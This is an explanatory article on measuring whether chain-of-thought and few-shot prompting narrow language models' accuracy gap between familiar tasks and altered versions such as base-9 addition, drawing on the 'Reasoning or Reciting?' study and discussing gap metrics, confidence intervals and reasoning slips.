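# Do chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting close the gap between familiar and altered tasks?

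## Familiar tasks, altered tasks and the two prompting methods

Chain-of-thought prompting and few-shot prompting are ways to improve a language model's answers without changing the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In few-shot prompting, the user puts solved examples before the question. Researchers introduced both methods between 2020 and 2022, and both raised scores on arithmetic and logic problems by large margins.

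Those gains came mostly on problems in their ordinary form. Language models often do much worse when one rule of a familiar task changes. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 1,000 two-digit additions in base 10, and it got them all right. In base 9, it got 23.4% right.

A task's default condition is its usual form, the one most common in the text that models train on. The altered condition, which many papers call "counterfactual", is the same task with one rule or assumption changed. The gap is accuracy in the default condition minus accuracy in the altered condition, under the same prompting method. For GPT-4 in base 9, it was 76.6 percentage points. How far can better prompting, trained reasoning and tools narrow such a gap? Do the gains show transfer, meaning improvement in conditions that did not appear in the prompt or the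 training? If some of the gap remains, is the cause in the model or in the testing method?

### One sum in two bases

In base 10, the rightmost digit of a number counts ones and the next digit counts tens. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the next digit counts nines instead. So 25 in base 9 means two nines plus five, which is 23 in base 10.

Take 25+18. The procedure is the same in both bases: add the right-hand column, carry if the column overflows, then add the left-hand column. The right-hand column holds 5 and 8, which make thirteen. In base 10, thirteen is one ten and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1; the left column gives 2+1+1=4, and the answer is 43. In base 9, thirteen is one nine and four, so one writes 4 and carries 1; the left column again gives 4, and the answer is 44. (A check in ordinary numbers: twenty-three plus seventeen is forty, which is four nines and four.)

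A decimal habit gives 43 in both cases. Text on the web pairs "5+8" with "13" far more often than with anything else, and copying the 3 from that "13" into a base-9 sum makes the digit off by one. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, use "5+5=10" as an example of the same slip, since the sum in base 9 is 11. A model may ignore the instruction about the base altogether, or it may work in base 9 and slip back into decimal at a single step. Both failures lead to 43, so the final answer alone does not show which one occurred.

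### Prompts, steps and examples

A language model estimates which text is likely to follow a given text. The given text is the prompt, and the model's reply is a continuation of it. The simplest prompt for the running example only describes the task:

> All numbers are in base 9, with digits from 0 to 8. What is 25+18?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls this setting zero-shot because the prompt contains no solved examples.

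Zero-shot chain-of-thought keeps the prompt free of examples and adds a request for reasoning:

> All numbers are in base 9, with digits from 0 to 8. What is 25+18? Let's think step by step.

The phrase "Let's think step by step" comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their method prompted the model twice. The first prompt ended with the phrase, and the model responded with a chain of reasoning. The second repeated the question and the reasoning, then added an ending such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" so that the model would give an answer a program could score. They used the same phrase for every task they tried, including arithmetic and tracking shuffled objects.

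Few-shot prompting puts solved examples, or demonstrations, in the prompt:

> All numbers are in base 9. 34+28=63. 14+15=30. 25+18=

Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into the text that GPT-3 could take in at once. The demonstrations don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Machine-learning papers call this "in-context learning", but Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training. The difference matters for base 9, where two sums might teach a model the carrying rule or might only show it which of several familiar procedures to run.

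Demonstrations can also include the working, which makes the method few-shot chain-of-thought:

> All numbers are in base 9. 34+28: 4 and 8 make twelve, which is one nine and three, so write 3 and carry 1. Then 3+2+1=6. The answer is 63. Now 25+18:

Zhou and colleagues describe the prompt formats using $x$ for a question, $y$ for its answer and $T$ for the steps between them. A zero-shot prompt is $x_{\text{test}}$ alone. A few-shot prompt is $[x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{test}}]$, and a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt is $[x_1, T_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, T_n, y_n, x_{\text{test}}]$. The last format contains much more information than the others. In base-9 addition, $T$ includes the full carrying rule, so the model only has to apply it to new digits.

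A reasoning model is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. For such models, a plain prompt and a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt differ less, because both produce reasoning steps.

### Elicitation

Prompts and demonstrations belong to a larger set of choices that evaluators call elicitation: everything they do to get a model's best performance, including tools, retries and further training. A prompt that goes beyond the two methods might run:

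> All numbers are in base 9. What is 25+18? You may run Python code. Convert your answer back to base 10 and check it before you reply.

This prompt works only if some software, called the harness, passes the code to an interpreter and returns the result. The harness includes the tools, memory, feedback and limits on attempts.

Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores below what it could reach with a better set-up. Kojima and colleagues gave what is still one of the clearest demonstrations, using a 2022 version of GPT-3. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the model scored 17.7% with a plain prompt and 78.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The weights were identical in both runs, so the first score badly understated the model's skill at multi-step arithmetic.

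In another of their tasks, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people have each flipped it or left it alone. With a plain prompt, it scored 12.8% with one wording of the phrase that draws out the final answer and 53.8% with another, "The answer is". This 41-point difference has little to do with reasoning about coins. There are only two possible answers, so the higher score is about what guessing would produce, and the lower one probably reflects replies in a form that the scoring program could not use.

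### The design of "Reasoning or Reciting?"

Most later work on altered tasks responds to or extends a test suite by Wu and colleagues, which circulated in 2023 and was followed by a shorter conference version, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024). They took 11 tasks on which models did reasonably well and changed one condition in each, so that the correct answers changed but the general procedure for solving the task stayed the same.

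| Task | Default condition | Altered condition | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Two-digit addition in base 10 | Bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 | Name the next number |
| Running code | State what a Python program prints; positions in a list count from 0 | "ThonPy", an invented language in which positions count from 1 | The same with very simple expressions |
| Writing code | Complete a Python function | The same function in ThonPy | Shared with the task above |
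| Syntax | Find the main subject and verb of an English sentence | English with the subject, verb and object in another order | Restore a three-word sentence to English order |
| Logic | Decide whether a conclusion follows from premises that fit common sense | Premises that violate common sense | Choose between the original and the rewritten premise |
| Space | Give coordinates for objects in a room | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | State the new directions |
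| Drawing | Write code that draws an object | The object upside down or turned | Add a line at the top and turn it too |
| Chords | Place fingers for a guitar or ukulele chord | One or two strings retuned | Name the first notes on each string |
| Melody | Name the *n*th note of a famous tune in C major | Another key | Name the *n*th note of that key's scale |
| Chess | Judge whether a short opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade starting squares | Say where those pieces start |
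| SET, a card game | Find the card that completes a set | The rule for one attribute inverted | Judge whether three cards form a set |

All of these conditions occur in practice. Programmers use base 16 and count from 1 in languages such as R, and guitarists retune their strings. Wu and colleagues wanted variations that are less common in text than the default, but they did not claim that these were absent from training data. They chose the number bases partly by how common they are. Bases 8 and 16 appear more often than 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

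They tested four models from early 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. All four are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how current models perform. They ran most tasks both with and without the prompt "Let's think step by step". For GPT-4 on addition, they also tried up to 16 worked examples. Neither method closed the gap between familiar and altered tasks.

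Their notation separates the skill from the conditions. A task is a function $f_w$ that takes an input $x$ to an output under a "world" $w$, the set of conditions in force. With $f$ as addition and $x$ as the pair (25, 18), $f_w(x)$ is 43 when $w$ is base 10 and 44 when $w$ is base 9. The model receives a description of the task and a description of the world, and its answer is the most probable continuation:

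$$h(f, w, x) = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{LM}}\big(y' \mid \text{prompt}_f(f, x),\ \text{prompt}_w(w)\big)$$

The experiment holds $f$ fixed, changes $w$, and compares how often $h$ agrees with $f_w$. Wu and colleagues argue that if the two versions are about equally hard, a drop in accuracy means that the model is fitted to the default version. But nobody has an objective measure of difficulty, and they concede that one could call base-9 or base-11 addition harder than decimal addition.

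Changing $w$ tests whether a model has overfitted to one variant of a task, which fresh questions within that variant do not test. In slides about the work, Wu and colleagues distinguish this overfitting from memorising particular items. New decimal sums guard against memorisation, since a model cannot have stored answers to sums it has never seen, but a model with a procedure that works only in base 10 would still get them all right.

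For bases other than 10, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the decimal one. Otherwise, a model could add in decimal despite the instruction and still get some sums right, such as 21+13, which is 34 in both base 9 and base 10. This filter makes the comparison slightly uneven, because the base-9 set contains only sums with a carry, while the decimal set also includes easier sums without one. GPT-4 got all the decimal sums right, including those with carries, so this difference explains little of its drop in accuracy.

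### The comprehension check

A model may answer wrongly in the altered condition for at least two reasons. It may be unable to carry out the task under the new rule, or it may have kept working under the default despite the description of the new rule. Wu and colleagues count the second case as a failure too, though it doesn't show whether the model can add in base 9. To separate the two cases, they paired each task with a comprehension check, a simpler question whose answer also depends on the changed rule. Formally, the check is another function $g_w$, with inputs chosen so that $g$ gives different answers in the default and altered worlds.

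In the arithmetic check, the model must give the next number. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9, which has no digit 9. The set had 200 items for each base. Half ended in the base's highest digit, which requires carrying, and half ended in 0, which does not.

The scores in base 9, without step-by-step prompting on the sums, show what the check adds.

| Model (early 2023) | Next-number check | Two-digit sums |
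|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.0% | 6.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Claude 1.3 | 47.5% | 0.2% |

A model that counted in decimal would get the items ending in 0 right and the others wrong, scoring 50%. On the sums it would score zero, because of the filter. Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 got almost exactly these scores, so their failure on the sums is weak evidence about addition; they may have been working in base 10 throughout. GPT-4's failure is stronger evidence, because it correctly answered at least 80 of the 100 items that require a carry but still missed three-quarters of the sums.

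The check has its own limits. Its prompt advised the model to count up through the preceding numbers, a hint that was missing from the prompts for the sums. Wu and colleagues also call their checks heuristic, since they relied on intuition to find a question "simpler" than the main task. A pass shows only that the new rule affected the model's answers in an easy case.

### Another meaning of "counterfactual"

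In the study of cause and effect, a counterfactual question is about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. For example, would a patient who took a drug and recovered have recovered without it? In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework, answering means inferring the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened, changing the one event, and working out the consequence. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) tests this skill by giving language models an observed pair of values from synthetic data and having them predict the outcome under a change.

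Base-9 addition involves no past event and no hidden circumstances to infer. The prompt states the rule, and the answer follows from it. The two senses of "counterfactual" are related, since Wu and colleagues informally describe their change of world as an intervention of the kind studied in causal analysis. But a result about one skill should not be read as a result about the other, and because papers on both use the same word, the term "altered condition" helps avoid confusion.

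### Why evaluators care

A benchmark score in the default condition can overstate general skill. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) provides a more recent example than GPT-4. It studied models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. When the questions set rules contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a three-billion-parameter model. Both models are small, so the figures can't be used to judge the strongest systems of 2026. The paper attributes the drop to the models reciting what they had memorised and not using the new premise. A comprehension check is meant to distinguish this failure from an inability to reason under the rule.

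A score can also understate a system's ability, as the word problems of Kojima and colleagues showed, and this error matters just as much to someone deciding whether a system can do something dangerous. A low score on an altered task may mean that the skill was narrower than it looked, or that the prompt was poor. Wu and colleagues thought it unlikely that any prompt would remove the gap they had found, but acknowledged that they could never rule one out.

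## How to measure whether a prompt narrows the gap

Let $A_{\text{default}}(p)$ and $A_{\text{altered}}(p)$ be a model's accuracy in the two conditions under prompt $p$. The gap under that prompt is

$$G(p) = A_{\text{default}}(p) - A_{\text{altered}}(p)$$

and the narrowing that a new prompt brings is

$$N = G(\text{plain}) - G(\text{new}).$$

The same quantity is easier to interpret with its terms in another order:

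$$N = \big[A_{\text{altered}}(\text{new}) - A_{\text{altered}}(\text{plain})\big] - \big[A_{\text{default}}(\text{new}) - A_{\text{default}}(\text{plain})\big]$$

A prompt narrows the gap by its gain in the altered condition minus its gain in the default condition. If a prompt raises a model's addition accuracy from 40% to 60% in base 9 and from 75% to 95% in base 10, it is worth using because it improves addition in both bases, but the gap is still 35 points.

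GPT-4's scores on three tasks from Wu and colleagues' 2023 suite illustrate the measure on real data. The new prompt for each task is "Let's think step by step". The last two columns compare errors and odds in the two conditions.

| Task | Prompt | Default | Altered | Gap in points | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Plain | 88.0% | 65.6% | 22.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
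| Word order | Step by step | 76.0% | 68.6% | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Logic | Plain | 93.8% | 74.1% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Logic | Step by step | 98.8% | 82.7% | 16.1 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Chess | Plain | 73.8% | 50.0% | 23.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Chess | Step by step | 87.8% | 53.6% | 34.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

### Word order: the default score falls

In the word-order task, the altered score is the average over the five orders of subject, verb and object that differ from ordinary English. Step-by-step prompting shrank the gap by 15 points, from 22.4 to 7.4, but only 3 of those points came from better answers in the altered orders. The other 12 came from worse answers in ordinary English, where accuracy fell from 88% to 76%.

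That does not close the gap in any useful sense. An evaluator can use the plain prompt for English and the step-by-step prompt for the other orders, and those two scores differ by 19.4 points. Any claim about a narrower gap therefore needs to include all four accuracies.

### Logic: points and odds disagree

The logic task has 81 items. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got 76 right in the default condition and 60 in the altered one. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 80 and 67. The gap narrowed slightly in absolute terms, from 16 items to 13.

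Counting errors gives the opposite result. Default errors fell from 5 to 1, a cut of four-fifths, while altered errors fell from 21 to 14, a cut of one-third. The error ratio is

$$R = \frac{1 - A_{\text{altered}}}{1 - A_{\text{default}}}$$

and it rose from 4.2 to 14. A related measure uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The gap in log-odds is

$$L = \ln\frac{A_{\text{default}}}{1 - A_{\text{default}}} - \ln\frac{A_{\text{altered}}}{1 - A_{\text{altered}}}$$

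and $e^L$ is the odds ratio. With the plain prompt, the default odds were 76 to 5 and the altered odds 60 to 21, a ratio of about 5. With step-by-step reasoning, they were 80 to 1 and 67 to 14, a ratio of about 17.

That rise depends on there being only one default error. With one more, the new ratio would have been 8. With two more, it would have been 5.4, almost exactly its starting value, and with no errors it would have been infinite. The error ratio has the same weakness when default errors are few. It can also understate the difference between conditions when both scores are very low. For example, accuracies of 5% and 1% give an error ratio of 1.04, although the model gets five times as many items right in one condition as in the other.

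Measuring the gap in percentage points has a different weakness. Suppose that a prompt adds one unit of log-odds to the model's performance in both conditions. Accuracy on the altered tasks then rises from 50% to 73%, while accuracy on the familiar tasks rises only from 95% to 98%. The gap narrows by 20 points even though the prompt helped both conditions equally in log-odds. This problem is well known in psychology. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example in which two influences have additive effects on the strength of a memory but appear to interact in recall rates, because the relationship between strength and recall isn't linear.

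No one knows how a language model's skill translates into accuracy, so the choice of scale is partly a convention. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* takes a useful test from measurement theory. To apply it to prompts, we draw a line for each prompt from its default score to its altered score. If the lines don't cross, the interaction can be removed by rescaling the scores without changing their order, but if they cross, no such rescaling can remove it.

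The word-order lines cross because one score fell and the other rose. That gap narrowed on every scale, though the fall in score is unwelcome. The logic lines don't cross, and points and odds give conflicting results. Chess is an intermediate case because the lines don't cross, but the gap widened in points, errors and odds. This agreement between several plausible scales makes the chess result fairly safe. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* relies on the same kind of support for a similar result about human memory.

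### Chess: reading a score against chance

GPT-4's score on the altered chess task rose from 50.0% to 53.6%. Half of the 400 openings it had to judge are legal in each condition, so random guessing would average 50%. At that level the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400}$, or 2.5 points. The higher score is about one and a half standard errors above 50%, which is too little to rule out guessing.

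Chance correction puts guessing at zero. If $c$ is the accuracy of a guesser, the corrected score is

$$A^{*} = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}.$$

For chess, the corrected default score rises from 48% with the plain prompt to 76% with step-by-step reasoning, while the corrected altered score rises from 0% to 7%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore went to ordinary chess. If $c$ is the same in both conditions, the correction doesn't affect whether the gap narrowed, because it multiplies every gap by the same number (two, in this case). It matters more when the conditions have different chance levels.

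The formula also assumes that a model without the skill guesses at random. This is doubtful for the chess items, because each opening is legal on one of the two boards and illegal on the other. A model that ignored the swapped pieces would therefore get the altered items wrong whenever its ordinary chess was right. At GPT-4's default accuracy of 87.8%, it would score 12.2%, far below chance. GPT-4 clearly did not ignore the swap throughout, and it named the new starting squares without error. But a model that judged about 55% of the openings on the swapped board and the rest on the normal one, with 87.8% accuracy on both, would also score about 53.6%. An average near 50% can therefore come from a model that applies the new rule about half the time.

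### Ceilings and floors

GPT-4's score on decimal sums was already perfect, so no prompt could raise it, and every point gained in base 9 counts as narrowing the gap, even if the prompt makes the model more accurate at arithmetic in general. Switching to log-odds does not fix this ceiling effect, because the odds of a perfect score are infinite.

Harder items are a better remedy. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 was 98.2% on two-digit sums, 87.1% on three-digit sums and 83.4% on four-digit sums. In base 11, the altered condition, the figures were 56.5%, 24.2% and 8.9%. With four-digit sums, base-10 accuracy has room to rise, but base-11 accuracy is too close to zero to fall much. With three-digit sums, accuracy can rise or fall in both bases, so they would test a new prompt better than the two-digit sums that most of the published comparison relies on.

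A weak model can look robust because its score on the familiar task is already too low to fall far. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested whether models follow the tables they are given by asking 214 questions about a football database and 214 matching questions about a copy with false facts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 5.1% correctly with the true facts and 0.9% with the false ones, a gap of 4.2 points. The version of the same model trained to follow instructions scored 68.2% and 43.5%, a gap of 24.8 points. The training made the gap six times as wide in percentage points but halved the odds ratio, from 5.7 to 2.8, though the 5.7 depends on only two correct answers with the false facts. Wang and Liu advise giving weight to a gap only when the model does reasonably well with the true facts.

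### Error bars for a difference of differences

The narrowing combines four accuracies, and each brings its own sampling error. If the four sets of answers were independent, with $n_k$ answers behind accuracy $A_k$, the standard error of $N$ would be

$$\text{SE}(N) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{A_k(1 - A_k)}{n_k}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval would run 1.96 standard errors either side of $N$. For logic, the narrowing is 3 items in 81, or 3.7 points, and the interval runs from about −10 to +18. These data can't tell a modest narrowing from a modest widening. On the odds scale they do no better: the ratio tripled, but the interval for that change runs from a fall by two-thirds to a rise by a factor of 31. For chess, $N$ is −10.4 points with an interval from −19 to −2, so the widening is probably real.

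It is wrong to assume that answers are independent when items come in matched sets. Wu and colleagues put the same 100 sentences into all six word orders, and a sentence with a confusing subject is likely to be hard in every one of them. If the answers for the five altered orders are counted as 500 independent answers, the interval for the 15-point narrowing is 3 to 27. If the model always got all five versions of a sentence right or all five wrong, there would be only 100 independent answers, and the interval would be −2 to 32. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that correcting for this kind of dependence tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

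Matched items also bring an advantage, because much of the variation between sentences cancels when one subtracts scores on the same sentence. For each item $i$, with $s_i$ for its score (averaged over the altered versions if there are several), one computes

$$d_i = \big[s_i^{\text{default}}(\text{plain}) - s_i^{\text{altered}}(\text{plain})\big] - \big[s_i^{\text{default}}(\text{new}) - s_i^{\text{altered}}(\text{new})\big].$$

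The mean of the $d_i$ is $N$, and its standard error is $\sqrt{\text{Var}(d)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of sentences, not the number of answers. Miller gives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it also applies to $d_i$. It usually produces a narrower interval than the formula for independent samples, but it requires the score on every item, which published tables of averages don't contain. The addition task allows less pairing because the suite has a separate random sample of sums for each base.

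Even the right formula for a confidence interval can be inaccurate on a small test. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many answers approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bell curve fits worst when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For 80 right answers out of 81, the usual interval runs from 96.4% to 101.2%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 93.3% to 99.8%. In odds, that is from 14 to 1 to more than 400 to 1, so the logic items leave the odds ratio very uncertain.

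When a model samples its words at random, its scores also vary between runs, and this variation can exceed the published difference between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons. Wu and colleagues mostly avoided this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, an item that the model would get right 51% of the time may count as a full success and one at 49% as a full failure, and in one of his examples this triples the smallest variance that the scores can have. He recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. None of these intervals accounts for an evaluator trying many prompts and reporting the best one.

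### Is base 11 harder in itself?

Wu and colleagues say their altered sums may be harder than decimal ones because base 11 has an extra digit to reason with and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Either difference could lower a model's score even if decimal habits caused no errors.

Scores in the other bases make the extra digit in base 11 an unlikely cause of a 60-point gap. Base 16 has six extra digits and base 11 has one, yet GPT-4 scored 63.0% in base 16 and 38.4% in base 11 with a plain prompt. Sums tend to be even longer in base 8 than in base 9, yet it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. The other three models in the study also did better in base 16 than in base 11, and better in base 8 than in base 9. Extra digits and longer sums can't explain that order, but the greater familiarity of bases 8 and 16 can. These results don't prove that base-11 addition is exactly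 as hard as decimal addition.

For other tasks, it is harder to rule out that the altered version is more difficult in itself. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. A model that works the same way also faces a harder task. Wu and colleagues reply that needing the extra step may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key.

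Matched items are the most direct control. Wang and Liu's football questions come from shared templates, so the true and false databases require the same lookups, joins and comparisons, and only the facts differ. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, had no gap between the two on questions about a single table, a gap of 10.1 points when it had to combine tables, and a gap of 18.9 points when it also had to filter or compare records. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on remembered facts more as the reasoning gets harder. The increase from no gap to 10.1 points supports this on any scale, but the increase to 18.9 points supports it only on some scales, because the odds ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.4.

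Matching also fails if the selection of items favours one version of the task. The 81 logic items are matched pairs, but Wu and colleagues chose only items where GPT-4 judged the premises true and its judgement of the conclusion as true or false matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could have got the originals right by judging the conclusion alone, without reasoning from the premises. Its default score of 93.8% may therefore overstate its reasoning and exaggerate the gap.

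Comparing two prompts removes part of the difficulty problem. If base 11 lowers a model's score by the same number of points under either prompt, that drop appears in both gaps and cancels in $N$. But step-by-step reasoning may well help more on hard tasks than on easy ones, familiar or not, and then the gap would narrow for reasons unrelated to the altered rule. To test for this, one can find a familiar task on which the model does as badly as in base 9 under the plain prompt, such as decimal sums with many more digits, and give both tasks the new prompt. If scores rise more on the base-9 sums than on the long decimal sums, the prompt helps with the altered rule beyond what it does for any hard sum.

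## Step-by-step reasoning, by prompt and by training

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If the prompt calls for only the answer to a sum, the model has to do all the arithmetic while producing those few tokens. This is awkward for addition because carries run from right to left but the model writes from left to right, so the leading digits depend on carries it hasn't written down.

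Written steps spread the work over more tokens. The model works out the right-hand column, writes the digit and the carry, and can use both when it reaches the next column. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $t_1, \dots, t_k$ for the steps, the single prediction $P(y \mid x)$ gives way to a series of easier ones:

$$P(t_1 \mid x) \times P(t_2 \mid x, t_1) \times \dots \times P(y \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

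But every step is also a new opportunity to fall back on the default rule.

### Slips in a base-9 sum

In base 9, 57+68 is 136. In the right column, 7+8 is fifteen, which is one nine and six, so one writes 6 and carries 1. In the left column, 5+6+1 is twelve, which is one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1.

In decimal addition, a column that sums to fifteen gets a 5, and one that sums to twelve gets a 2. A model working column by column in another base can revert to decimal in one column but not the other, and its answer then shows where it made the mistake.

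| Right-hand column | Left-hand column | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | Base 9 | 136 |
| Decimal | Base 9 | 135 |
| Base 9 | Decimal | 126 |
| Decimal | Decimal | 125 |

Only 125 is ambiguous, because a model that ignored the base altogether would also give it. Both columns carry 1 in either base, so mistakenly using base 10 in one column doesn't affect the next. In other sums, it can. In 35+24, the right-hand column adds up to nine, which is written as 0 with a carry in base 9 but as 9 without a carry in base 10. The base-9 answer is 60, but using base 10 in the right-hand column alone gives 59, with both digits wrong.

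A model may also convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the total back. For 57+68, this gives 52+62=114, which is 136 in base 9. This method uses more familiar arithmetic, but it takes more steps and has a characteristic error. A model that skips the first conversion adds 57 and 68 to get 125, converts that to base 9 and answers 148.

If a model gets each of $k$ steps right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets the whole chain right with probability $q^k$. Writing out the steps then raises the score only if $q^k$ is higher than the accuracy without them. When Wu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 23.4% to 38.6% in base 9 and fell from 100% to 98.2% in base 10. If each column counts as one step, $q$ was about 62% in base 9 and 99% in base 10. Fairly unreliable steps still helped in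 base 9 because accuracy without them was so low, but in base 10 GPT-4 already got every sum right.

This model of errors is sometimes roughly right, but it is too simple. For base 9, it predicts 24% accuracy on three-digit sums and 15% on four-digit sums, and GPT-4 scored 32.2% and 14.6%. For base 16, it predicts 64% and 55%, but GPT-4 scored only 33.2% and 9.1%, so slips in base 16 must have become more common as the sums grew longer.

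### GPT-4 with and without the phrase

Wu and colleagues' 2023 suite allows 14 comparisons of this kind for GPT-4. For tasks with several altered versions (word order, space, drawing and the two chord tasks), the altered scores below are averages across those versions. Code writing is missing because Wu and colleagues did not try the phrase on it. The rows are ordered from the largest narrowing of the gap to the largest widening, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

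| Task | Default, plain | Default, steps | Altered, plain | Altered, steps | Gap, plain | Gap, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SET | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.0 | 61.0 | 79.0 | 39.0 |
| Ukulele chords | 39.8 | 20.4 | 1.9 | 10.2 | 37.9 | 10.2 |
| Base 11 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 61.6 | 41.7 |
| Base 9 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 76.6 | 59.6 |
| Word order | 88.0 | 76.0 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
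| Base 16 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 37.0 | 24.2 |
| Guitar chords | 47.5 | 42.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 | 35.2 | 25.2 |
| Melody | 48.2 | 64.3 | 20.4 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |
| Logic | 93.8 | 98.8 | 74.1 | 82.7 | 19.7 | 16.1 |
| Running code | 58.4 | 73.5 | 18.6 | 24.8 | 39.8 | 48.7 |
| Drawing | 82.0 | 86.0 | 56.3 | 50.0 | 25.7 | 36.0 |
| Chess | 73.8 | 87.8 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 23.8 | 34.2 |
| Base 8 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 17.7 | 38.0 |
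| Space | 79.0 | 98.0 | 30.3 | 25.5 | 48.7 | 72.5 |

The gap narrowed in nine rows and widened in five. The clearest success is SET, where GPT-4 was perfect at the ordinary game with either prompt and its accuracy under the inverted rule rose from about one in five to three in five. The melody task also improved, with both scores rising and the altered one rising more, though the default score is based on only 56 questions.

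On the ukulele task, the gap narrowed by 28 points, but 19 of those came from GPT-4's score on the standard tuning falling by half. The result is therefore weaker than the SET result, though it looks almost as impressive. Using the better prompt for each tuning would still leave a gap of about 30 points. The word-order result has the same problem.

In two of the five rows with wider gaps, running code and chess, both scores rose, but the familiar score rose more. In the other three, base 8, space and drawing, the altered score was lower with the phrase. The drop in drawing was 6 points over 300 drawings and could easily be chance, but the drop in base 8 was 22 points over 1,000 sums, which is too large to be chance.

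Of the four models, only GPT-4 gained much from the step-by-step prompt in base 9. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 6.6% to 9.8%, while Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 stayed below 1% with the prompt. In base 16, Claude 1.3 fell from 32.4% to 6.6% and PaLM-2 from 23.4% to 1.2%. If a model does the individual steps poorly, working through them can be less accurate than answering directly.

### Why steps sometimes lowered scores

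Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the phrase may hurt performance. It may make a model overthink, because a request for careful reasoning implies that the task is hard, and a model that treats an easy task as hard may make mistakes on it. Or the model may have memorised which answers go with which questions without having a procedure for deriving the answers, in which case it makes errors when it has to write the procedure out.

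Both ideas predict that step-by-step reasoning will lower accuracy on tasks the model already does well without it, and several results fit. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 lost 12 points on ordinary English word order and 19 on the standard ukulele tuning. PaLM-2 dropped from 98.7% to 82.2% on decimal addition, the most familiar task in the suite.

The base 8 results fit the memorisation account especially well. GPT-4 scored 59 points higher in base 8 than in base 9 when it answered directly, but only 22 points higher when it reasoned step by step, although the procedure is the same in both bases. This would be expected if GPT-4 recalled many of its direct answers in base 8 and relied less on recall when it worked through the columns. Base 16 is also common in text, yet step-by-step reasoning raised the score there by 11 points. The two results are compatible if recall was weaker in base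 16, where the direct score was only 63%, but nobody predicted that pattern.

Neither explanation fits the spatial task. Overthinking and memorisation should both hurt the default version first, but GPT-4's default score rose by 19 points. Among the altered versions, the phrase helped most with the one that swaps north and south, where the score rose from 57% to 71%. Wu and colleagues note that this layout is less unusual than it seems, because some plotting software inverts the vertical axis. On the other five altered versions, which rotate the compass, swap east and west or shuffle the directions, the average fell from 25% to 16%. Written steps therefore helped with the two most familiar layouts and mostly hurt with the rest.

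GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly at least 99% of the time in the comprehension check, so a slip during the reasoning explains its errors better than a misunderstanding of the rule. Sentences about rooms and compass points tend to put north at the top, and a longer chain contains more sentences where the model could revert to that convention. Confirming this would require reading the chains.

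Slips could also explain, simply, the results for running code and chess, where both scores rose but the default score rose more. Small differences in accuracy per step add up over a long chain. If a model gets 95% of its steps right under the usual rule and 85% under the altered one, the gap is 18 points on a two-step task and 40 points on a ten-step task. Writing out the steps can therefore make long tasks possible and also widen the gap.

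### Shift ciphers: common and rare versions of one task

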